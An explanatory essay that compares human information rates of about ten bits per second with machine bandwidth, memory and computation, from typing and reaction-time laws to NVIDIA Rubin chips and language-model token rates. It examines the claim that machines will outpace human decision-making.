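# Information rates, memory and computation in people and computers, and whether machines will outpace human decision-making

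## What is being compared, and the argument built on it

Engineers measure the traffic on a cable in bits per second, and psychologists use the same unit to measure how fast people make choices. On that scale, people are far slower than computers. A high-definition video stream carries about 5 million bits per second, and a typical American home connection downloads about 262 million, according to The New York Times (2024). The person watching the video acts on about 10 bits per second. The figure for people comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review by two Caltech neuroscientists of measurements going back most of a century.

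Comparisons of memory and reaction speed also show large gaps between people and computers. These gaps are often the basis for a political conclusion that decisions will pass to machines, because people are slow and society has grown too complicated for any one person to assess. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what each number measures.

### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information someone gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. A fair coin toss gives one bit. A choice among eight equally likely options gives three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining options, to identify the one chosen (log₂ 8 = 3).

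Options are seldom equally likely, and a choice that an observer can predict conveys less. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, captured this with a quantity called entropy, the average information per choice:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th option. If a customer is equally likely to order any of the eight dishes on a menu, every pᵢ is 1/8 and H is 3 bits. If a regular orders the same dish nine times in ten and spreads the remaining orders evenly over the other seven, H is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 6.13, or about 0.75 bits. The waiter learns a quarter as much on average from each of the regular's orders, even though the menu is the same length. If the regular always orders the same dish, H is 0 and the waiter learns nothing from the order.

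Written English is fairly predictable, because the preceding letters narrow down what the next one is likely to be. A letter would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, but *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter for real text. Calculating a typist's information rate from the number of keys on the keyboard therefore greatly overstates it.

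### Five quantities

Popular comparisons of people and computers mix up five quantities. Streaming a two-hour film involves all five. The *raw data rate* is the number of bits per second that a signal carries, whether or not anyone uses them, and for this film it is 5 million. The *task-relevant rate* is the number of bits per second that change the outcome of a defined task. If the viewer's task is to note once a minute whether the detective is on screen, this rate is at most one bit a minute, however sharp the picture. *Storage capacity* is the number of bits a medium can hold, and the whole film takes up 36 billion bits, or 4.5 gigabytes. *Operations per second* is the number of elementary processing steps a device performs each second, such as the arithmetic that turns the compressed stream into pixels. *Latency* is the delay between an input and the response to it, such as the wait between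 pressing pause and seeing the picture stop.

A high value for one of these measures implies little about the others. A 20-terabyte drive that spends a day in the post carries data at about 1.9 billion bits per second, seven times the rate of the home connection, but with a latency of a day. A high number of operations per second does not guarantee low latency either. The mathematician von Neumann (1958) pointed out in *The Computer & the Brain* that some steps need the results of earlier steps and cannot run alongside them. A thousand slow processors may therefore match one fast processor in operations per second and still take much longer to produce an answer.

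Von Neumann also used one quantity in place of another when he estimated the capacity of human memory from a raw data rate. He supposed that each of the brain's 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in about 14 bits per second, assumed that nothing is ever truly forgotten, and multiplied the total rate by a 60-year life to get 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. Multiplying a task-relevant rate of 10 bits per second by the same lifespan gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits, some 14 billion times less.

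The task-relevant rate needs the most care of the five, since somebody has to decide what counts. Zheng and Meister observe that the entropy of behaviour has no natural value on its own: the more finely an observer measures a person scratching a toe, in microns rather than centimetres, the more distinct movements there are and the higher the entropy. A task removes the difficulty. For a typist, two different keys are two different actions, while striking a key in 91 milliseconds rather than 92 makes no difference to the manuscript and goes down as noise. What they then calculate is the mutual information:

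I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the person's next action, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context C, which is the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person performs flawlessly, H(A|C) is zero.

So a person's information rate in bits per second always depends on the task and the material. A typist who copies page after page of the same letter conveys almost no information, however well she types. Her capacity is the highest rate she could reach with the best possible material. Zheng and Meister note that people seldom work at capacity outside demanding jobs and competitions.

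In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an essay on brain–computer interfaces, Jiang (2026) separates three levels: the signals an implant can record, the brain states software can tell apart in those signals, and the rate at which the user can select and confirm what they mean to express. Extra electrodes directly increase the signals recorded. They can also help with the other two levels, for instance by reducing errors, but Jiang expects the gains to shrink as the implant grows.

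### A camera pointed at static

A video of the static on an untuned television shows how far a raw data rate can differ from a task-relevant rate. A high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels at 24 bits each, or 49.8 million bits, so thirty frames a second produce about 1.5 billion bits per second. Compression reduces this to roughly 8 million for ordinary footage, with no loss that most viewers notice, according to *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025). It works because neighbouring pixels and successive frames resemble each other and so are predictable. In ideal static, every pixel is independent of every other and the entropy is as high as the raw data rate, so no method can shorten the recording without losing some of it.

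By that measure, television static contains more information than anything else a camera can film. Yet a viewer who only has to say what is on the screen learns nothing from it after the first glance, because the answer is the same for every frame. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011), a manuscript on machine vision, attributes the difference to the purpose the data serves. Shannon's theory deals with reproducing data at the far end of a channel, where every bit matters, but most of the data may be useless for recognising or locating an object.

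The static is useless for that task, but someone who wanted random digits for a cryptographic key could use it, and for them the task-relevant rate would be high. Relevance depends on both the signal and the task, so examining the signal alone will not reveal it.

The contrast between the video stream and its viewer compares a raw data rate for the machine with a task-relevant rate for the person. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones of one eye, the cells responsible for daytime vision, can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. That is six times the raw data rate of the home broadband connection, while the viewer's task-relevant rate is 26 million times slower than the connection.

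Machines also discard most of their input. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, which Zheng and Meister count as extracting 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. That reduction doesn't make the network slow. Any advantage it has over a person sorting the same photographs lies in how many it labels per second and how often it is right, and the size of the image files doesn't indicate either.

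### The argument and its ancestry

The comparison is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Von Neumann estimated that a nerve cell needs about 15 thousandths of a second before it can respond normally again, against a millionth of a second or less for a vacuum tube or transistor, which made the machine's parts 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But the brain's parts were 100 million to a billion times better on size and energy use, so the brain still performed about 10,000 times more operations for the same size or power. He expected efficient brains to do many things at once and efficient machines to do them one after another. Two years later the psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many channels active in parallel, and computers as very fast and accurate but limited to one or a few elementary operations at a time.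 He wanted a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results, and computers would do the clerical work. An informal log he kept of his working hours in 1957 showed that such work took about 85 per cent of the time he thought of as thinking. He accepted that machines alone would do the thinking in the distant future, and guessed that people might have 15 years to use the partnership before then, or 10, or 500.

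In its present form the argument consists of four claims:

1. People's information rates, working memory and speed of response are small and nearly fixed.
2. Those of machines are large and growing.
3. Society has become more complex than any individual can assess.
4. So machines will outpace human decision-making.

Some writers don't rely on the claim about society. Zheng and Meister hold that machines will excel at any task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". They imagine roads rebuilt for vehicles that process kilobits per second, and think people would be wise to avoid those roads as snails should avoid a highway. A speaker quoted in Edge's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* likewise expects our artifacts to process more information than we physically can. The claim about society comes separately from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's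 account of how agents choose with limited information, time and computing ability.

"Simply" is too strong a word in that sentence about computing power. Computing power is measured in operations per second, whereas excelling at a task means producing the right few bits at the end of it. More operations will help where a lack of computation limits performance. That may well be true of a great many tasks, but it has to be shown for each kind of task, and a growth rate for processors does not show it.

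The conclusion also does not follow from the claim about society. No individual assesses a whole economy today or needs to, because ministries, firms and markets divide the work among thousands of people, who use written records and computers. The first claim describes the limits of one unaided person, who is a poor stand-in for "human decision-making". A society too complex for a person to assess may also be too complex for a machine, even one with a higher data rate, because the missing information may be of a kind that nobody has collected.

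### Four meanings of "outpace"

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "outpace" can mean that machines decide faster, decide more often, decide better, or hold the authority to decide. A spam filter illustrates all four. It classifies a message in a fraction of a second, faster than its owner could read the subject line, and it does so for every message, so it also decides far more often. Whether it decides better depends on how much junk it lets through and how many genuine emails it loses, compared with a person reading the same mail, and on how much the owner minds each kind of mistake. If the filter deletes the messages it rejects, it also has the authority to decide. If it moves them to a folder for review, the owner formally keeps that authority but can give most of it up, without deciding to, by never opening the folder.

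When a machine acts both quickly and well, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from speed. Zheng and Meister report that in competitions of the strategy game StarCraft, programs may play against people only if they are limited to a rate of actions that people can sustain. A program under this limit cannot win just by making more moves, so it has to choose better ones.

Authority can stay with people even when the machine is much faster. Licklider mentions that SAGE, the American air-defence computer system of his day, already suggested courses of action, and someone else must still decide whether to accept a suggestion.

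The figures for human and machine rates bear most directly on how fast and how often each can decide. Showing that machines decide better requires evidence about outcomes, measured against a standard that somebody has chosen. The authority to decide depends on law, contract and habit, and people who have no time to decide for themselves can hand it to a machine that decides no better than they do. Licklider expected that time pressure to be strongest in the military. He thought a company president could usually wait for a briefing, but a military commander could not safely count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

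## How many bits per second people take in and act on

To find the task-relevant rate of an activity, Zheng and Meister count only the actions that matter to the task, weight each by its probability, and divide the resulting number of bits by the time taken.

An advanced typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 2 words per second. At 5 characters to a word and about 1 bit per character of English text, that comes to

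2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister explained the same calculation differently in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and identifying one of them takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The figure of 1 bit per character is the least certain part of the calculation. At 1.5 bits, the top of the range given earlier for English, the same typist conveys 15 bits per second. Random letters carry 4.7 bits each, so she would convey 47 bits per second if she could type them at her usual speed, but Zheng and Meister note that typists slow down drastically when the text is random.

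### Cubes, cards and binary digits

Blindfolded speedcubing can help show whether a typist could take in information much faster than she can type it, because the competitor first studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the study phase took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. (Zheng and Meister print the exponent as 16 instead of 19, but their 65 bits are right.) Dividing 65 bits by 5.5 seconds gives 11.8 bits per second. Cubers also tend to spend about as long looking as turning, which suggests that their hands aren't much slower than their eyes.

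The cuber has to remember what he saw for at least ten seconds, so memory might limit his rate. In the memory sport of speed cards, contestants study a shuffled deck and start to recall its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52! possible orders, about 2²²⁶, and the 2018 record holder studied one for 12.74 seconds. That is 17.7 bits per second, so the rate was no lower even though the wait was thirty times longer than the cuber's. In another event, contestants study random zeros and ones for five minutes and then write them out. The record is 1,467 digits at one bit each, or 4.9 bits per second.

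These are the best performances in the world by people who trained for a single event, so they are good evidence of the human limit but not of an office worker's usual rate.

Zheng and Meister also estimate the speed of thought when a person has no input to process and no movement to make. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the thinker was choosing among about a million things (2²⁰). That choice amounts to about 20 bits and takes a few seconds, so the rate is 10 bits per second or less.

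### Reaction times and pointing

Laboratory measurements of this kind began in the early 1950s. William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps had just lit. Their reaction times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, and Ray Hyman then found that the relation was a straight line when he expressed the choices in bits. The Hick–Hyman law is

RT = a + b·H

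RT is the reaction time and H is the entropy of the choice in bits. The constant a is the time taken by steps that don't depend on the number of options, such as moving the finger. The constant b is the extra time for each bit. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a paper on human–computer interaction theory, includes this law among three that describe how people use computers.

Hyman's participants gained information at about 5 bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds per bit. If a is 0.2 seconds, a person facing eight lamps needs 0.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 seconds. A person facing four needs 0.6 seconds, because each halving of the options saves 0.2 seconds. The rate of 5 bits per second excludes a, which is the same however many lamps there are. Over the whole reaction, the person with eight lamps handles 3 bits in 0.8 seconds, or 3.75 bits per second.

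Later experiments with other designs gave rates from a few bits per second to ten. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how unpredictable a display was and how long people saw it. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control, which selects and prioritises what reaches conscious attention, at 3 to 4 bits per second, based on the point at which accuracy fell.

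Paul Fitts extended the approach to movement. A pointing movement is harder if the target is far away or small, and Fitts expressed the difficulty in bits:

ID = log₂(2D/W)  MT = a + b·ID

D is the distance to the target, W is its width, ID is the index of difficulty and MT is the time the movement takes. Reaching 16 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Someone who moves at 10 bits per second gets there in 0.4 seconds if a is negligible, and halving the target's width adds a tenth of a second. A "bit" here measures precision, because the hand has to end up in one small region out of the many it could have reached.

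Fitts asked practised participants to move their forearms rapidly between small targets in four tasks. They reached 10 to 12 bits per second in bursts of about 20 seconds. People using a computer mouse are slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports mouse rates of 4.9 to 6.4 bits per second when people pointed along a line and 4.8 to 5.4 when they pointed across a plane.

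### Why speech comes out at 13 or at 39

Two methods of estimating the information rate of speech give answers that differ by a factor of three. Zheng and Meister start from the narration speed recommended for instructional presentations in English, 160 words a minute. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, this gives 13 bits per second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues analysed recordings in 17 languages and multiplied the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second. The result was around 39 bits per second for all the languages, because those spoken faster carry less information per syllable. For example, a language spoken at 8 syllables per second with 5 bits in each would convey 40 bits per second, and one spoken at 6 syllables per second with 6.5 bits in each would convey 39.

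Most of the difference comes from how the two methods treat redundancy. The value of 1 bit per character already accounts for the predictability of English. Coupé's estimate omits much of the predictability of speech, as his team acknowledged, so the true rate is lower than 39 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) treats 39 as the rate for the sounds of speech and cites Bergey and DeDeo's separate estimate of about 13 bits per second for its words. Their estimate does not come from narration speeds, so its agreement with Zheng and Meister's figure gives some support to the lower value.

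Reading appears to be faster still. The eye rests on each spot of text for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in 7 to 9 letters there. That is 28 to 45 characters per second, or 28 to 45 bits per second at 1 bit per character. This estimate is probably too high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the usual speed for non-fiction as 238 words a minute, or about 20 characters per second. Zheng and Meister's remark that speed readers triple their rate to 700 words a minute also implies about 20 characters per second for ordinary readers. The reading figures also depend on the reader absorbing every letter, whereas a typist's rate is measured from what she types.

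The table shows the rates that Zheng and Meister collected, with the way they arrived at each.

| Activity | How the bits are counted | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a key to match a lamp | Hick–Hyman slope | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | Possible placements of each piece | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second, 1 bit each | 10 |
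| StarCraft, professional | Key presses, at most 1 bit each | 10 |
| Rapid pointing movements | Fitts's index of difficulty | 10–12 |
| Studying a cube before a blindfolded solve | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute, 1 bit per character | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7–9 letters per fixation | 28–45 |
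| Recognising objects | Names given after a half-second view | 30–50 |
| Speech in 17 languages | Bits per syllable × syllables per second | 39 |

The Tetris entry looks like a mistake. A T-shaped piece can land in at most 36 ways, which is 5.2 bits, and the best players place three or four pieces a second, so the rate is about 18 bits per second at most. Multiplying 36 by 3.5 pieces a second before taking the logarithm gives the published 7. The StarCraft figure applies only to the height of a battle, when a professional makes 1,000 actions a minute, which Zheng and Meister generously count as 16.7 bits per second.

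The figure for recognising objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which fifty people saw a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Most could name two objects. Choosing a name from about 1,000 picturable nouns takes 10 bits, so two names make 20 bits in half a second, or 40 bits per second. But participants could keep working out what they had seen after the picture disappeared, and counting that time would lower the rate.

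The lowest and highest values in the table differ by a factor of ten, and the median is about 11. Zheng and Meister expect their estimates to be correct within a factor of two. "Ten bits per second" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is good enough for a comparison with a home broadband connection, which would hardly change if the figure were 40 instead of 10, but too rough to show that one person or keyboard layout is faster than another.

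The table also doesn't show that people process information at a constant rate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, argue that this idea came from simple tasks with only a few choices. They studied tracking, in which a person's movements have to follow a changing visual signal. People can anticipate the predictable part of the signal with very little processing, so they separated that part from the corrections people make when something unexpected happens. The amount of information in those corrections rose with the difficulty of the task. This is consistent with a maximum rate that people approach only when a task requires it.

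### What the senses take in

The cones of the eye respond to light with a voltage that varies over about 100 millivolts. If an experimenter repeats exactly the same flash, the voltage still fluctuates by about 1 millivolt, so a cone can signal roughly 100 distinguishable levels. Its signal has a bandwidth of about 20 hertz. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity of such a noisy channel:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

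B is the bandwidth, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power is proportional to the square of voltage, so S/N is 100², or 10,000, and C is 20 × 13.3, or about 270 bits per second. Multiplying this by the 6 million cones of one eye gives the 1.6 billion bits per second mentioned earlier.

The eye sends much less than this to the brain. The optic nerve has about 1 million fibres, which send brief electrical pulses called spikes. Strong stimuli can make the fibres fire about 50 times a second on average, and experiments on many kinds of nerve cell suggest that a spike carries about 2 bits. Multiplying these numbers gives an upper limit of 100 million bits per second, so the retina compresses the signal by a factor of ten or more.

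Other estimates are even lower. Xie and Alanwar describe recordings by Koch and colleagues from seven types of cell in the guinea pig's retina, which gave about 875,000 bits per second for the whole eye. Scaling this up to the million fibres of a human optic nerve gives about 10 million. A table that Manfred Zimmermann published in the 1980s also gives 10 million for vision, with 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. Modern researchers have measured single nerve fibres in the skin, but Xie and Alanwar know of no newer total for touch.

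Zheng and Meister call the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output the sifting number. They round the input to 1 billion bits per second:

10⁹ bits/s ÷ 10 bits/s = 10⁸

The senses can take in about 100 million bits for each bit that affects what a person does. Using the capacity of the optic nerve instead of that of the cones lowers this ratio, the sifting number, to 10 million, and using the guinea-pig estimate lowers it to 1 million.

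The rate for the cones is also a capacity, which they would reach only if every cone had a strong, rapidly changing signal unrelated to its neighbours' signals. The television static described earlier comes closer to that than any ordinary scene. Zheng and Meister accept that sensory cells seldom work at capacity. The sifting number is therefore the most that the eye could transmit divided by what a person achieves in a demanding task, and both quantities are smaller in everyday life.

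### One thing at a time

Whichever estimate is right, the gap is at least a millionfold, and slow nerve cells do not explain it. A cell in the cortex fires only a few times a second on average, but at 2 bits per spike that is about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. The cells are not especially unreliable either. A single fibre of the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a feature to within a millisecond, and in one experiment the firing of a single cell in a monkey's cortex distinguished two images as precisely as the monkey did. Zheng and Meister also find little sign that the brain keeps many duplicate cells as insurance. Each point of the primate retina has just one cell of each type, with very little overlap.

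They attribute much of the gap to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The retina produces a million signals at once, and the first visual area of the cortex analyses them in about 10,000 modules working in parallel. Deliberate thought, however, proceeds one step at a time. A person at a party hears many voices but follows one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, although examining them in parallel would be an enormous advantage.

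The main laboratory evidence is the psychological refractory period, the delay in responding to a second signal that arrives soon after a first. Suppose two tasks each take 0.4 seconds alone: 0.1 to perceive the signal, 0.2 to choose a response and 0.1 to make the movement. The second signal arrives 0.1 seconds after the first. The person has perceived it by 0.2 seconds but is still choosing the first response until 0.3. If people can choose only one response at a time, the second choice runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and the movement ends at 0.6. The second response then comes 0.5 seconds after its signal instead of 0.4, even if the tasks use different senses and different hands.

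Serial processing only partly explains the gap, because it leaves open why thought is serial. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could think 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. This would reduce the sifting number from 100 million to 100,000. He called people's inability to think this way "a deep mystery".

Psychologists have often proposed that all tasks compete for a limited central resource, but nobody has identified it, and the brain does not seem short of neurons. One simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many laboratory findings on simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, the region most associated with planning, has about 5,000 times as many.

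In one evolutionary explanation, the first nervous systems steered animals towards food and away from danger. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it doesn't need to work out several routes at once. If abstract thought later took over the same machinery, it would have inherited the restriction. In support, Zheng and Meister mention that memory champions memorise digits and cards by imagining a walk through a familiar place. This history would explain why a serial brain was once good enough, but not what enforces the restriction in the brain today.

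Zheng and Meister suggest that the billions of neurons behind slow, deliberate thought might be there to switch the brain between tasks. Making tea involves about 45 small subtasks, and a speed-card contestant alternates between recognising a card and storing it every few tenths of a second. Each subtask needs different information from the senses and different movements, so switching would mean rerouting these signals each time. The idea remains speculative because most experiments on the brain regions concerned use tasks too simple to show such switching, such as an animal choosing repeatedly between the same two options.

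### Photographic memory, visual detail and unconscious learning

Zheng and Meister argue that people see less of a room sharply than they think. Most people feel that they take in far more than 10 bits per second, and a glance around a room seems to give them a sharp, coloured picture of all of it. But resolution falls steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, which readers can confirm by fixing their eyes on one letter and trying to make out letters further along the line. People don't notice because they see detail wherever they choose to look. Guests at a dinner party who close their eyes and try to describe the table soon find how little they retained.

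Claims of photographic memory don't change the estimate much. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he drew 1,000 buildings after a 45-minute flight, each correctly in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. A 1970 report described a woman who could mentally combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots that she had seen on different days, each for two minutes. That would require nearly 100 bits per second, but no later study has confirmed the report.

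People might also absorb a great deal without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister test this idea using the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex reorganised to suit. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw lines at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that restriction perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other regularities of the visual world, such as the typical mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe. They are much the same in every part of a scene, so the brain need not learn them separately for each part.

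The calculation shows how little a brain may need to store after a huge amount of exposure. But information can guide behaviour without being stored for long. Someone walking over loose stones uses sight, hearing and the feel of the ground to stay upright, and a minute later she no longer needs that information.

### Movement that nobody decides on

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised this objection in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025), a comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, they accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition but deny that it holds for the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had earlier told *The New York Times* that the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a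 trip would lead to "a vastly higher bit rate". He called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Matt Angle offers a rough number on the website of Paradromics, which makes brain–computer interfaces. He divides the body into 14 major joint groups, allows each just 10 positions and records the posture 10 times a second. One of 10 positions takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so

14 joint groups × 3.32 bits × 10 per second ≈ 465 bits/s

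This is nearly 50 times Zheng and Meister's figure. Angle points out that people can control many joints to within a degree and that the body has more than 200 independent ways to move.

The estimate assumes that any joint can move to any position within a tenth of a second, whatever the other joints are doing. If a joint can only stay where it is or move to a neighbouring position, it has three options instead of ten, and the total falls to about 220 bits per second. Links between joints, such as those that make the legs alternate in walking, would reduce it further. Using 100 positions per joint instead of ten would double the original estimate to 930 bits per second. As with the scratched toe, there is no defined task, so the result depends on how finely positions are divided and is closer to a raw data rate than to a task-relevant rate.

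Jiang uses the Rubik's cube to show what Zheng and Meister count towards the information rate. A skilled solver chooses a few times a second which face to turn or which learned sequence to use, and these choices count. The solver must also grip the cube, coordinate muscles and correct small errors by touch, but this only carries out a choice already made, so it adds nothing to the count. Jiang cautions that existing estimates come from what people do with their natural bodies, and that the brain might form plans faster than this, which nobody has yet measured.

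Keeping one's balance is also a task, however, and success depends on small corrections. Leaving these out is reasonable when someone solves a cube, but that does not settle how much information they carry when someone runs down a rocky path. A fair measurement would compare the unexpected pushes and slips with the corrections that follow, much as Lam and Zénon did for tracking. Zheng and Meister attempted something similar using published recordings of how hard a tethered fly tried to turn as its surroundings rotated, and calculated 0.62 bits per second. One neuron in a fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about the same kind of motion. The low figure suggests that automatic control can also have a low information rate, but it covers only one direction of turning, and a fly in free flight controls several at once.

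The two sides disagree more about what to count than about the brain. Zheng and Meister themselves distinguish an "outer brain", which handles sensory and muscle signals at very high rates, from an "inner brain", which uses a few bits to choose what to do. Their estimate is a good guide to what the inner brain does in a demanding task, but it is almost certainly too low for everything a nervous system does.

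Decisions in government, business or law are deliberate, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them. But it measures how many distinguishable choices a person makes and does not account for how hard each one was. A court that spends a year on a case before finding for one side or the other conveys at most one bit, a rate about 300 million times lower than a typist's. A coin toss would take a second but convey nothing about the case, because the result would not depend on the evidence.

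## How fast machines communicate, and whether people could be linked to them at that speed

A typical American home connection carries 26 million times as many bits per second as its user acts on, but it is slow compared with the equipment in a data centre. NVIDIA lists three data rates for Rubin, its AI processor of 2026. Each chip exchanges data with its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, with the other chips in its cabinet at 3 terabytes per second, and with the rest of the data centre at 0.45 terabytes per second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the memory rate is about 154 trillion bits per second. The other two figures count traffic in both directions, with half that traffic each way, so the chip can send 12 trillion bits per second to the other chips and 1.8 trillion to the network.

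Ethernet, the usual standard for wired networks, is approaching similar speeds. A version that carries 1.6 trillion bits per second was still going through ballots in August 2026, according to an email from John D'Ambrosia (2026) to a mailing list of the IEEE, the engineering association that sets the standard.

NVIDIA's figures are specifications for the most the hardware can carry, and they change. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in September 2026 the company lowered the memory rate from 22 terabytes per second and the chip-to-chip rate from 3.6, without announcing either change. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes the lower chip-to-chip rate to trouble keeping the electrical signals clean, and lists a rival AMD chip at 23.3 terabytes per second for memory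 and 3.6 between chips. Differences of this size hardly matter in a comparison with people.

These chips reach that speed by running thousands of channels side by side, as the retina does, and no single wire is anywhere near that fast. The memory comes in stacks, each with 2,048 connections, and the industry standard specifies 8 billion bits per second for each connection. That makes 2 terabytes per second for a stack, and a chip has several stacks.

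If a person's rate is 10 bits per second, the chip's network link is 180 billion times faster and its memory connection is 15 trillion times faster. Most of the memory traffic is repetition, however. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called parameters, and the chip must read the ones it needs from memory each time the model produces a piece of text. If the needed parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the model produces 100 pieces a second, 10 terabytes cross the memory connection every second, nearly all of it the same 100 gigabytes read repeatedly.

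### The typist's measure applied to a language model

The pieces of text that a language model reads and writes are called tokens, and one token is about four characters of English. For a model that writes 100 tokens per second, the calculation used for the typist gives

100 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 400 bits/s

That is as much as forty advanced typists produce. The calculation leaves out the electrical activity inside the chip, just as it leaves out how hard the typist presses the keys.

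According to its specifications, one Rubin chip can read 100 gigabytes of parameters 192 times a second, so a model of that size could write at most 192 tokens per second, or 768 bits per second, in a single conversation. A cabinet of 72 chips can read 1,400 terabytes per second in total. Sharing the model among them raises the limit to 14,000 tokens per second, although the chips would lose much of that speed waiting for one another's results.

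A language model can read faster than it writes. It has to write tokens in order, because each depends on the ones before it, but all the tokens of a prompt (the text a user supplies) are available from the start. The chip can therefore read the parameters once and apply them to thousands of tokens together, so its arithmetic speed sets the limit. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 200 billion for a model that uses 100 billion parameters. Rubin's listed speed on 8-bit numbers is 17.5 million billion operations per second, which allows 87,500 tokens, or 350,000 bits, per second. At that rate the chip would read a novel of half a million characters in a second and a half, while a person reading 20 characters per second would need seven hours. Real systems are slower than these theoretical maximums, and very long prompts take extra work per token.

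A company can also run many copies at once. Each time a chip reads the parameters, it can use them for many conversations, so one chip might run 100 conversations at 100 tokens per second each, or 40,000 bits per second in total. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a data centre that draws 100 megawatts. At that rate per chip, the data centre would write 1.6 billion bits per second.

| What is measured | Bits per second | Multiple of a person's 10 bits/s |
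|---|---|---|
| One model writing 100 tokens per second | 400 | 40 |
| One chip reading a prompt, at most | 350,000 | 35,000 |
| A data centre of 40,000 chips writing | 1.6 billion | 160 million |
| One chip's network link, one way | 1.8 trillion | 180 billion |
| One chip's links to other chips, one way | 12 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| One chip's connection to its memory | 154 trillion | 15 trillion |

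The same chip is forty times or 15 trillion times faster than a person, depending on the row. Only the first row compares one writer with another on the same measure. A fortyfold advantage is still large, since it cuts eight hours of typing to twelve minutes.

A data centre is better compared with a population than with a person. Eight billion people at 10 bits per second could produce 80 billion bits per second, as much as fifty of these data centres. Copies also add information only when they work on different things. If a thousand copies give the same answer to the same question, the last 999 answers add no information for the user.

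### A program that prints pi

A program that prints a billion digits of pi every second gives no new information to anyone who recognises the sequence. That person can work out the next digit without seeing it, so its entropy is zero, however fast the program runs. An observer who only counted the digits would find each of the ten about equally often, and would estimate log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, per digit and 3.3 billion bits per second for the program.

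A typist's copy conveys information because the reader has not seen the manuscript. A reader who knows English and has read everything typed so far still has about 1 bit of uncertainty about the next character. If she could also see the manuscript, she would learn nothing from the copy.

The digits might still be worth having, since an engineer who needs the billionth digit of pi would much rather look it up than compute it. Entropy doesn't reflect the calculation this saves, because it describes what an observer could predict with unlimited time to calculate. Similarly, people pay accountants to work out the tax they owe, even though the amount follows from the figures on the form and the tax rules, so an ideal observer would learn nothing from the accountant's answer.

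Like the digits of pi, text from a language model can be fully determined by a calculation. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the software always takes the most probable one, the whole text follows from the parameters and the prompt, and anyone with a copy of both could reproduce it. More often, the software picks tokens at random according to these probabilities. That makes the text harder to predict, but the added bits come from a random-number generator and carry no information about the world.

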